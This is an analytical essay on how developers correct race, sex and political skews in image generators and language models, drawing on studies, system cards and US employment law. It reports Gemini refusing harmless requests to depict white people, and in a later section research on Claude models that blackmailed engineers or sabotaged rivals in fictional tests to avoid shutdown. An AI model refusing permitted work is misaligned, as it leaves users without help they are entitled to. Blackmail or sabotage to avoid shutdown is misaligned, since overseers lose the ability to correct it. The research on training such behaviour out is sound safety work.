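In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini, previously called Bard, using a model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War, of Founding Fathers who weren't white, and of a woman as pope. "Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis" (The Verge, 2024) described a request for a US senator from the 1800s. The results included what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although the first woman entered the Senate in 1922. Other users reported that Gemini refused to draw white people but drew members of other groups.

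Google paused generating all pictures of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that Google had users all over the world and wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people. He wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should have produced exactly that.

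Raghavan named two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, which explains the soldiers and senators. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive, which could explain the refusals to draw white people. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

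His account doesn't explain how the tuning worked, what demographic shares it aimed for or whether the refusals affected some groups more than others. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who had worked at Google, told The Washington Post that the company might have been adding ethnic terms to users' prompts. She also suggested that it might have generated more pictures than it showed and prioritized those of people with darker skin. Prompt rewriting was a reasonable guess because OpenAI had used it with DALL-E 3, but Raghavan's word "tuning" fits other methods equally well.

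In August 2024 Google announced that Gemini would draw people again, using a new model called Imagen 3. The feature returned first for paying subscribers who wrote in English. Google still didn't allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors.

### What had gone wrong?

Many critics thought that Google had the wrong aim and cared more about diversity than about truth. A 2025 US executive order cites such pictures in making the same criticism. The reported refusals are the best evidence for this view, because a system built only to add variety would not need to refuse a request for a white family. Figures on which requests the system refused could have tested the charge, but Raghavan gave none. The pictures of soldiers are weaker evidence, because it is unlikely that anyone at Google wanted to show the German army of 1943 as diverse.

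Raghavan thinks the aim was sound but lacked limits. This explains the pictures well, because the same tuning that made pictures of the Founding Fathers inaccurate would have done no obvious damage to a picture of dog walkers. The historical pictures were easy to recognise as overcorrected because most people know roughly who signed the Declaration of Independence. But "a range of people" isn't a specific target, so nobody could have shown whether Gemini also overcorrected its pictures of dog walkers.

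Others thought the fix was superficial and wronged the people it was meant to include. Mitchell argued that companies should improve the data instead of adjusting the results afterwards. The Verge pointed out that pictures showing women of colour as nineteenth-century senators erase the discrimination that kept such women out of the Senate. On this view, a measure meant to counteract past injustice had hidden it. A picture of a Black man in a Nazi uniform is worse, because it shows him as a perpetrator in a regime that persecuted Black people.

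This objection is strongest for historical pictures, where it seems right. It also applies somewhat to the present, since a generator that always shows equal numbers of male and female engineers hides the fact that few engineers are women. Better training data wouldn't necessarily avoid this. Collecting photographs so that half the engineers in them are women is the same choice as adding "female" to half the prompts, but harder to notice. Training on more pictures of female engineers also wouldn't teach the model which requests are about the past.

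### How much accuracy did diversity cost?

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, July 2024) measured how much historical accuracy image generators lost when asked for diversity. It tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, which newer models have since replaced. It couldn't include Gemini because Google had stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

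The researchers collected 756 groups of participants in historical events, 600 for race and 156 for sex. For each group, a language model used Wikipedia passages to work out which races or sexes had taken part and which had dominated. Two people checked 130 of the entries and found about 93% correct. The researchers then asked for pictures of each group, first plainly and then with one of two added instructions, such as "from diverse racial groups". A classifier assigned every face to one of seven racial groups and one of two sexes.

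Suppose everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture correctly includes white people and correctly leaves out four other groups, but it wrongly includes two, so its main score is 5 out of 7, or 71%. It also shows two groups too many. The table gives DALL-E 3's averages for race, combining the two diversity instructions.

| Request to DALL-E 3 | Right about which groups appear | Groups too many per picture |
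|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With a diversity instruction | 56.5% | 2.1 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 63.9% | 1.6 |
| The same, with facts a language model recalled | 63.5% | 1.7 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 1.0 |

The diversity instruction cost about eight percentage points of accuracy. Across both models and both characteristics, Wan and colleagues put the average loss of accuracy at 11% and the growth in the gap between depicted and real diversity at 182%. The second figure sounds dramatic partly because some of the starting values were tiny. For sex, DALL-E 3's excess went from 5% to 21%, which is a fourfold increase. (The study reports identical results for both models under one of the instructions about sex, apparently a copying mistake, so the figures for race are safer to use.)

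Plain requests, with no diversity instruction, already produced inaccurate results about 35% of the time. DALL-E 3 may have been rewriting some of those prompts, but Stable Diffusion 2.0, which had no such step, did about as badly, with 63.7% accuracy. Some of the apparent errors must also come from the classifier and the answer key. Even so, removing every diversity instruction would have left these generators far from historically accurate. In the tests of race, the instruction made the people more diverse in only 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in about two-thirds of those.

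Wan and colleagues proposed using a language model to add facts to the image generator's prompt. The model either looked up who had taken part in the event or relied on its training. Asking the language model to think step by step was less reliable. Its reasoning sometimes correctly stated that only men had been present, then included a plan to change that because of the diversity instruction.

Retrieved facts raised accuracy above that of the plain requests. But the remedy searched Wikipedia the same way the researchers had when compiling the answer key, so some of its advantage may come from reading the same passages. The test also used only historical requests. If a system looked up facts for "an engineer" too, it would retrieve the fact that few engineers are women and might undo the correction its developer had chosen. The remedy therefore needs a rule for deciding which requests are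 about facts.

### What current generators do

The technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) gives Google's figures for the model with which Gemini resumed generating pictures of people. Google generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and classified the faces. Women made up 36% of the faces, up from 30% with Imagen 2, and the three lightest of ten skin tones accounted for 59%, down from 71%. Age was also skewed, with 86% of the women and 60% of the men looking younger than 35.

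Google wanted the pictures to reflect that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse". That aim doesn't set a target proportion either, because one woman among 100 doctors would meet it. In another test, the share of prompts that produced people of only one sex fell from 50% to 15%. This measure is similarly lenient, because a prompt passes if just one picture shows someone of the other sex.

*Imagen 3* reports no score for historical accuracy. It mentions that testers looked for historical inaccuracies, and that in a separate check of prompts for historically defined groups, the model did what users would expect. A number would have been useful, given why Google had paused the feature.

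OpenAI published more detail when it replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with a generator built into the language model GPT-4o. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two systems on prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". Of the people DALL-E 3 pictured alone, 86% were men and 14% were women, and the share of women rose to 21% with the new generator. In 2023, however, OpenAI had described DALL-E 3's default people as mostly female. That description was based largely on trial users' requests, while the later test used the company's own prompts, so a developer that corrected the skew in one set of prompts could easily have made it worse in the other.

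The company generated 20 pictures for each prompt and checked whether at least one showed a person whose sex differed from the most common one. Among prompts about individuals, 46% passed, up from 35%. The test is easy to pass. If a model has a 5% chance of drawing a woman in each picture, a prompt will pass 64% of the time, because the chance that all 20 pictures show men is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

OpenAI also measured the balance within each prompt by its entropy:

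H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of women. H is 0 if everyone has the same sex and 1 for an even split. If every prompt had produced 21% women, H would have been 0.74. The reported average was 0.27, about what a split of 95 to 5 gives. Most prompts must therefore have produced nearly all men or nearly all women, which the overall figure of 21% conceals.

The results for race show how much the choice of baseline matters. The white share of people pictured alone fell from 90% to 67%, and OpenAI concluded that the new model was less biased on all its measures. Most of the change came from the share of Black people, which rose from 0% to 19%. The combined share of East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people fell from 7% to 4%. Measured against the world's population, the standard OpenAI had adopted in 2022, the new model underrepresented Asians even more than the old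 one. Entropy doesn't reflect this because it measures how evenly people are spread across groups, regardless of which groups they are.

By then the company had dropped that standard. OpenAI wrote that its figures didn't imply a single correct balance, and that it eventually wanted underspecified prompts to produce people suited to the user's location. A request for a doctor might then produce different images in Lagos and in Oslo. This would suit many users, but OpenAI didn't say whether the images would reflect the local population, the local profession or something else.

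The 2025 card also includes a test aimed at Gemini's kind of failure. It used prompts with one expected answer, such as "The founding fathers", and scored how often the people in the images matched that answer. The new model reached 97% and DALL-E 3 reached 92%. Wan and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 much lower marks, partly because they scored it differently and partly because they asked about hundreds of less familiar events. A score of 97% on famous cases is good evidence that OpenAI had fixed the most embarrassing errors, but we can infer little from it about how the model would draw dock workers in a medieval port. If a user explicitly asks for something unhistorical, OpenAI expects the model to draw it.

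OpenAI's reports from 2026 contain no comparable figures. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, focus on whether the safeguards block forbidden content such as sexual or violent images. Neither has a section on the sex or race of the people depicted. OpenAI has since released version 2.6, and its *Deployment safety* page describes the card for that version as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. OpenAI may still correct its images and test them internally, but the cards for versions 2.0 and 2.5 state no target that outsiders could check.

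Version 2.0 has a setting called thinking mode that lets it search the web before drawing. This resembles the remedy Wan and colleagues tested and could help with historical requests, but OpenAI doesn't report whether it does.

Independent audits have found large skews in newer systems, though they rarely test the latest ones. Balestri's 2026 audit classified more than 95% of the faces from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as white, while OpenAI had reported 67% in 2025 for an earlier generator. The two studies used different models, prompts and classifiers, so comparing them can't show that OpenAI weakened a correction, but the 2025 figures may no longer hold.

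Prompt rewriting, which OpenAI once used to make the people in images more varied, can also make them more stereotyped. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Baumann, 2026) used 8,960 prompts in 15 languages to examine how DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 rewrite prompts. The systems added the fewest cultural markers to prompts set in the US and far more to those set in non-Western or non-English-speaking places. For these places, they also used the same narrow, stereotyped vocabulary whatever the topic.

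To find out whether the rewriting caused the stereotypes, Baumann fed both the original and the rewritten prompts to generators that don't rewrite prompts. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures, so the added words were a cause. Fine-tuning the image model wouldn't remove those words, and an audit of only the finished pictures couldn't have traced the stereotypes to them.

Rewriting a prompt can make the picture less like what the user wanted, even when it adds nothing about race or sex. Popular AI cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a given picture by describing it. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of the advantage that DALL-E 3 otherwise had over DALL-E 2. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can read the revised prompt, which the system returns with the picture. Most people who use a commercial generator can neither see the revision nor turn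 it off, so if they ask for an engineer and unexpectedly get a woman, they can't tell whether the model or the rewriting caused it.

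## Correcting a language model

A language model can write a story about an engineer, rank engineers' CVs, explain why few engineers are women, and advise a girl who is considering engineering. A developer who wants more women in the stories may not want to give women extra points in the ranking, and certainly doesn't want a less accurate explanation. But the same weights produce all four outputs, so a correction aimed at one can change the others.

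### Where a skew can enter

Developers filter the enormous collections of text they use to train language models. In "Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" (2021), Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a collection of web pages whose makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The filter had removed about 42% of the pages in African American English, against about 6% of those in white American English. A developer could also filter to correct for historical injustice, for instance by dropping racist forums, but would run the same risk of losing other text.

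A model trained only on such text, called a base model, merely continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually collect preference ratings. People, or another AI, compare two answers and pick the better one. Software learns from these choices to score answers, and further training pushes the model towards high scores without letting it drift too far from where it began. In idealised form, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

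p(answer) × exp(score ÷ β),

where p(answer) is the probability before this training and β sets how firmly the training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose that 25% of a model's stories about engineers have a female engineer, and that raters who compare two otherwise equal stories choose the one about a woman 55% of the time. The usual way of learning scores turns this preference into a gap of ln(55 ÷ 45), or 0.2. If β is 0.1, the odds of a female engineer grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and her share of the stories rises from 25% to 71%. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, but a slight taste among raters can become a large skew, much as guidance exaggerates a slight advantage in an image generator.

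Written principles can replace part of the raters' work. In "Constitutional AI" (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles. An AI then used such principles, including some against racist and sexist answers, to choose between pairs of answers. A principle against sexist answers doesn't specify whether an answer that favours women counts as sexist, so the choice depends on how the AI interprets the word.

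The last place a developer can correct the model is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer adds to the start of every conversation. OpenAI's rule about giving each descent an equal probability in pictures was one such instruction. An instruction like this takes almost no effort to write, and the developer can withdraw it within minutes.

A skew from any of these sources is harder to see in text than in pictures. An auditor of an image generator can ask for 100 engineers and count the women. A language model would need separate tests for stories, recommendations, factual questions and moral advice, and many of its answers contain nothing to count. A slightly warm letter of reference for a woman looks normal until somebody compares it with the letter for a man with the same record. Researchers therefore change only the person's sex or race in otherwise identical questions,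 as the CV audits did. This method can detect a difference in treatment, but only in the questions they thought to ask.

### Seventy kinds of decision

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues applied this method to Claude 2.0, their own company's model at the time. They had a language model write questions about 70 decisions, such as granting a visa, approving a loan or going on a date, in which "yes" was always the good outcome for the person. They then filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five races, which gave 9,450 questions.

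For each question they recorded p, the probability that the model gave to "yes", and converted it to log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A group's discrimination score is the average difference between its log odds and those of a white man of 60. They chose a white man as the baseline because white people and men were historically privileged, but chose 60 only because it was the middle of their age range. If the white man had a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of 1 would give a member of the group a 73% chance.

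Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over this man, and disfavoured people older than 60. When the questions implied race and sex through names instead of stating them, the advantage shrank but stayed statistically significant for every group except Black people. Rewriting the questions as bulleted lists or in emotional language changed the size of the effects but not their direction. The result for age suggests that the model had not learned a general lesson about helping disadvantaged groups, because older people face discrimination too.

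The scores are based on the probability that the model answers "yes", not on the final decision. A rise from 95% to 98% adds almost a full point to the score, but a user who takes the likelier answer gets "yes" both times. The study is therefore good evidence that the model leaned in a certain direction, but it shows little about how many people would have received a different decision.

Tamkin and colleagues removed most of the lean without retraining the model, by adding instructions to the prompt. One of the most effective said that the law forbade the model to consider protected characteristics, and another said to decide as if it had never seen them. With these, the average score fell to about 0.15, enough to move an even chance to 54%, and the model's decisions still had a correlation of about 92% with its original ones. They deliberately left open whether a user should apply such a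 fix, since that depends on one's view of affirmative action. But their choice of scale isn't neutral on that question, because a score of zero means identical treatment.

The researchers could only speculate about the cause of the skew. The people who rated answers may have had different preferences from the median American voter. Or the developers may have trained the model on prompts meant to counteract racism and sexism, and the model may have generalised from these to favouring certain groups, which would make the skew an overcorrection. Claude 2.0 is now several generations old, and nobody has established which explanation was right.

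### When identical treatment is the mistake

Identical treatment is sometimes wrong, so developers cannot simply push every such score to zero. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. US law allows the government to draft men but not women, and a synagogue may prefer Jewish candidates when it hires a director. Language models have overlooked relevant differences between groups. Claude said that military fitness requirements were the same for both sexes, and Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

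Researchers' fairness tests can encourage language models to ignore group differences. A model could pass 32 of 37 earlier tests by doing so. More than half also did not specify whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. For example, when a test asks a model to complete "The woman worked as", a typical job and an unstereotyped one could both be reasonable answers.

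Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions in each set call for distinguishing between two groups, and the other half call for treating them alike. Four sets concern facts, such as which sex is overrepresented in an occupation, and four concern values, such as which of two insults does more harm. Each model gets two marks per set:

difference awareness = A ÷ 1,000,

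contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + F),

where A is the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out a group and F the number on which it picks one out although it should have treated both alike. A model with 600 correct distinctions and 200 false ones gets 0.60 and 0.75. Guessing gives about a third on both.

The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored 0.95 or higher on two popular fairness tests, one built from Tamkin and colleagues' questions, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new tests. Models that did better on a general knowledge exam also had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. All ten models are out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The gap between the two kinds of test is still a good reason to distrust a high score on the older kind.

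The researchers tried four prompts that told models to be unbiased, including one from the Claude 2.0 study, on three of the larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could switch to saying that neither sex was. So a prompt that removes discrimination from loan decisions can introduce errors into factual answers. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to draw distinctions even where they shouldn't have.

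The questions about values have a baseline of their own. One is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, white Americans, or neither, and the correct answer in the key is Black Americans. A reader who opposes affirmative action would get this question wrong on principle. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of these values, and they advise against averaging the eight sets into one score. That makes their standard easier to dispute than one hidden in a supposedly neutral test. The factual questions don't have this problem, though several depend on US law or statistics.

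### Violence against men and women

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, looked for side effects of efforts to include women. They gave OpenAI's models short sentences in the style of a schoolchild and asked them to imagine the writer. On a scale from 0 (always the stereotypical answer) to 1 (always the opposite), GPT-3.5 scored 0.05 for stereotypically feminine sentences and 0.54 for masculine ones. It often imagined a girl who loved football but hardly ever a boy who loved ballet. GPT-4o had a smaller gap, with scores of 0.03 and 0.25. When the child had drawn "a boy with blonde curls" as a self-portrait, GPT-3.5 still imagined a girl in nine of ten attempts, and it cited diversity as a reason in five of those nine.

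The asymmetry in moral questions was more serious. GPT-4 was asked 50 times whether it would be acceptable to harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and it answered 1 every time. Its average answer was 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing a person's life. The gap was similar for abuse (1 for a woman, 4.2 for a man) but not for torture (4.25 for a woman, 4.74 for a man), where the difference could be chance.

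In a more detailed story, a bomb disposal expert could get a disarming code only by kidnapping and hurting an innocent person. The researchers varied the sex of both people and ran each version 20 times.

| GPT-4's average approval, from 1 to 7 | Violence against Adam | Violence against Anna |
|---|---|---|
| By Andrew | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| By Amanda | 6.40 | 3.10 |

When asked to rank harassment, abuse, torture and killing by how wrong they were, GPT-4 made no distinction between male and female victims. But its answers were inconsistent when the two sexes came up in separate conversations, which is how users normally encounter them. A developer who checked for bias by asking the model to compare the two directly would have missed this.

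Fulgu and Capraro blame the later stages of training, where human raters may have rewarded particular concern about violence against women. They argue that if GPT-4 had picked up a general protectiveness towards women from ordinary text, the same effect should have appeared for torture. This is plausible, but they had no version of GPT-4 without that later training to compare. Repeating one sentence 50 times also measures how consistently GPT-4 responds to that sentence, not how it treats the subject in general. In a pilot, GPT-4 also strongly disagreed with misgendering somebody to prevent the apocalypse, so it may have learned to reject certain topics without weighing anything. The story about Adam and Anna suggests that this isn't the full explanation, because it contains none of the obvious trigger words and still produced the largest gap.

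More recent evidence shows an asymmetry in the same direction, but a much smaller one. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) tested seven models on conflicts between values in settings such as family and work. Its measure of direction favoured the female side in every model, at 51.8–54.6% against 45.4–48.2% for the male side. The tasks differ too much from the earlier ones to tell whether the asymmetry has faded since GPT-4 or was always slight outside extreme dilemmas.

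### Ten American lives for one Japanese

A far more widely quoted finding, from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers gave the model pairs of outcomes and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They never asked it for an exchange rate. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders to get the probability of each choice. From these probabilities they estimated a utility for each outcome, which is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome.

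To compare lives, they varied the number of people N and fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

then looked for the numbers at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. By this measure GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. Asked outright, the same model might deny ranking nationalities at all.

The formula makes the rates look more dramatic than the underlying choices. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(difference in b ÷ a). The value of a reflects how much the number of people affects the model's choices. If the model chooses almost the same way for ten people as for a hundred, a is small, and even a mild preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate. A rate of ten to one means that switching the country affects the model's choices as much as multiplying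 the number of people by ten. It doesn't mean that the model would let ten Americans die if it had to act.

Critics have focused on the forced choice. In "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in the format of such questions could greatly alter a model's apparent values. When they let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference between lives in different countries, neutral answers replaced much of the ranking. As in Rozado's test with pairs of CVs, a very faint preference can decide a forced choice. The wording is also ambiguous, because a model that prefers the "state of the world" in which Pakistanis survive may be responding to what it infers about conditions in Pakistan.

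"LLM Exchange Rates Updated" (2025), by a blogger who writes as Arctotherium, applied the method to newer models and to race, and found similar results. Most models' answers implied a much lower value for white lives than for others, while Grok 4 Fast's were close to equal. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but the replication also used forced choices, so it can't address the objection to them.

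It is unclear whether these rates are a side effect of a correction. A model trained to make amends for past injustice might well value lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States, but a model could also learn the same ranking from ordinary text. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences grow more alike as the models get larger, and they suspect this is because companies train them on overlapping text.

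They treat any departure from one to one as a bias, and few people would object to that for lives. For other goods, the baseline is less obvious. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) examined how much compensation models propose for a one-hour delay in different countries. Equal amounts would treat everyone's time as equally valuable, while amounts in line with local wages would be closer to what the delay costs. The paper does not endorse either baseline. It found that models differ in the amounts they propose and in how easily a change in wording shifts those amounts.

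### Political lean

Companies also correct their models' political lean, which requires choosing a baseline even though the aim isn't to make up for past injustice. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and it blamed the text available on the internet. Meta's idea of neutrality was a model that can explain both sides and refuses neither. It reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok, xAI's model, and that refusals on debated topics fell from 7% to below 2%. Meta didn't publish the questions it used.

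The cause of language models' political lean is also open to doubt. David Rozado's "The Political Preferences of LLMs" (2024) found a left lean in finished assistants but not in base models, which suggests that the lean comes from later training. However, base models often answer political questionnaires incoherently, so they may only appear to be in the centre.

xAI worked through the system prompt. In May 2025 Grok started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and began publishing them. By early July they told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if these were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on the social network X. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness and later mainly blamed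 other instructions, which had led Grok to imitate the tone of the posts it answered. Its neutral point was apparently the evidence with the media's supposed bias taken out, and it offered no test of whether Grok had reached it.

"Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs", published by OpenAI in October 2025, describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five on each topic, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. A neutral answer by this standard expresses no political opinion of the model's own and doesn't shift towards the user's. The GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual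 use showed signs of political bias, partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics.

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with "Measuring political bias in Claude", which treats symmetry as neutrality. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests that set the same task from opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and one against it, and a model judges whether both answers are equally thorough and willing. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Llama 4, which Meta had placed level with Grok, scored 30 points lower here. The companies used different questions and different versions of Grok, but they also measured political balance differently.

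Anthropic released its test for others to run, so its standard is easy to check. But measuring symmetry has the weakness Wang and colleagues found in fairness tests. If the evidence strongly favours one side, a model that defends both equally well still gets full marks. Both companies' tests are also built around American politics, and a centrist position in the US may be well to the left or right of centre elsewhere. The US government demands neutrality from the models it buys, so companies have a commercial reason to score well by an American standard.

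Mazeika and colleagues suggested taking the standard from the public. They retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, simulated from US census profiles, and its political bias decreased. This approach at least makes clear whose views count. But the simulated citizens may not respond as real ones would, and the assembly would not represent users in other countries.

### How far does a trained correction spread?

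Tamkin and colleagues' second explanation for Claude 2.0's lean was that a correction had spread too far. The best evidence on how training spreads comes from research on Claude models that, in fictional tests, blackmailed engineers or sabotaged rivals to avoid being shut down or to reach a goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.

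Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. But the model's behaviour did not improve as much in a broader set of audits that didn't resemble the training.

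A dataset in which users described their own dilemmas and Claude gave them thoughtful advice reduced misconduct in the tests as much as the largest set of direct examples did, with only 1/28 of the text. The model trained on it also did best in the broader audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of them were about blackmail. Such improvements persisted through later training.

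If corrections for sex and race behave similarly, a developer who trains a model on paired CVs until the gap disappears may have fixed little else, and could no longer rely on the CV test to detect problems elsewhere. Teaching the model a reason for the correction should change its behavior more broadly, but the model could also apply that reason where it doesn't fit. "Managers have underrated women, so give them the benefit of the doubt" might improve a hiring tool that learned from biased ratings, but it would be a bad rule for deciding whom to hurt in an emergency. "Treat men and women alike" would suit the emergency but produce wrong answers about the military draft.

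Examples of a behaviour alone may not determine which reason for it a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of written principles before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the principles in those documents. A thousand stories with female engineers could teach a model that women are often engineers, that it should avoid stereotypes, or that users like to read about women.

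Models don't always apply even broad lessons widely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in situations their safety training doesn't cover, models go back to habits learned from ordinary text. If so, an incomplete correction should leave the old stereotypes in place wherever nobody trained against them. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to hiring prompts, the gaps that appeared favoured women and Black candidates, which a return to old stereotypes doesn't easily explain.

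A direct test would be to train only one of two copies of a base model with the correction, then give both the same stories, CVs, legal questions and moral dilemmas. Tamkin and colleagues mentioned the cost of training large models as an obstacle to this kind of work. But Anthropic has since made many such comparisons to study blackmail, using smaller models and short additional training. A developer could do the same for a correction by sex or race before releasing it.

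## Checking a hiring correction against US discrimination law

The engineering firm that interviewed 45 men and 15 women could change that result in several ways, which US law treats very differently. The main statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers public and private employers with at least 15 employees. It imposes two duties, and an employer trying to meet one can easily violate the other.

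### Two duties that can conflict

An employer must avoid disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under a 1991 amendment, printed in the U.S. Code (2011), an applicant need only prove that one of these characteristics was a motivating factor in the decision, even if the employer had other reasons. A man denied an interview partly because he is a man can therefore sue. The employer's wish to make up for the past exclusion of women is not in itself a defence.

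The employer must also avoid unjustified disparate impact, a duty the Supreme Court established in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out Black workers more often than white workers, and neither was significantly related to how well people did the work. The Court held them unlawful, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

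Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A disparate-impact case now has three steps, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) explains. The applicant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

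At the engineering firm, a rejected woman would have to show how much of the gap in selection rates came from the degree and licence requirements and how much from the software. The firm could easily defend the licence requirement if the work legally requires a licence, but it would also need evidence that the software's scores are related to job performance. If it added points to women's scores to avoid her lawsuit, male applicants could sue it for discrimination.

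### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

In the 1980s, public employment offices in many states reported the results of a federal aptitude test as percentiles within each applicant's own racial group. A Black applicant and a white applicant who gave the same answers could get different scores. Congress banned this practice, known as race-norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The act makes it illegal to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

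Software that scores each CV from 0 to 100 and passes everyone above 80 works much like a test with a cut-off. Congress prohibited employers from setting separate cut-offs on such a test, such as 80 for men and 76 for women, or giving every woman four bonus points. The ban has no exception, even for an employer who can show that the original scores understate women's ability.

A supplier could argue that a score computed from a CV isn't a "test", since Title VII doesn't define the word and the applicant hasn't answered any questions. That argument may be right for some tools, but it would be hard to make for an online assessment. It also wouldn't help the supplier much, because the general rule against disparate treatment would still apply.

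The ban doesn't cover age, and the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that the federal age discrimination law doesn't stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. An employer could therefore give applicants over 40 extra points without breaking either federal rule, although state law might forbid it.

### When an employer may prefer one group

The Supreme Court has allowed some deliberate preferences, including one at a Kaiser Aluminum plant in Louisiana in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). Black people made up 39% of the local workforce but less than 2% of the plant's skilled craftworkers. Kaiser and the union reserved half the places in a craft training programme for Black employees until the two shares roughly matched. Brian Weber, a white employee with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued. The Court held that Title VII permitted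 the plan because it was meant to break down an old pattern of segregation, left half the places open to white workers, and would end when it reached its goal.

*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended this reasoning to sex. A county agency in California promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, although he had scored 75 in an interview and she had scored 73. No woman held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft positions. The Court upheld the promotion, noting that the agency had treated sex as one factor among several and had set aside no jobs for women.

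Both employers relied on a "manifest imbalance" in a job from which a group had traditionally been absent. They didn't have to admit to past discrimination of their own, an admission that would have exposed them to further lawsuits. *Johnson* also settled the baseline. The employer compares its workforce with the local labour market if the job needs no special training, and with the people who have the qualifications if it does.

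For engineers, the relevant comparison is with the pool of qualified workers. Suppose that 4 of a firm's 100 engineers are women, compared with 16% of qualified engineers in the area. The firm could argue that this is a manifest imbalance and adopt a temporary plan to reduce it. It would struggle to defend a target of 40%, which has no connection to the pool. Equal shares, the simplest target for an image generator, would be even harder to justify.

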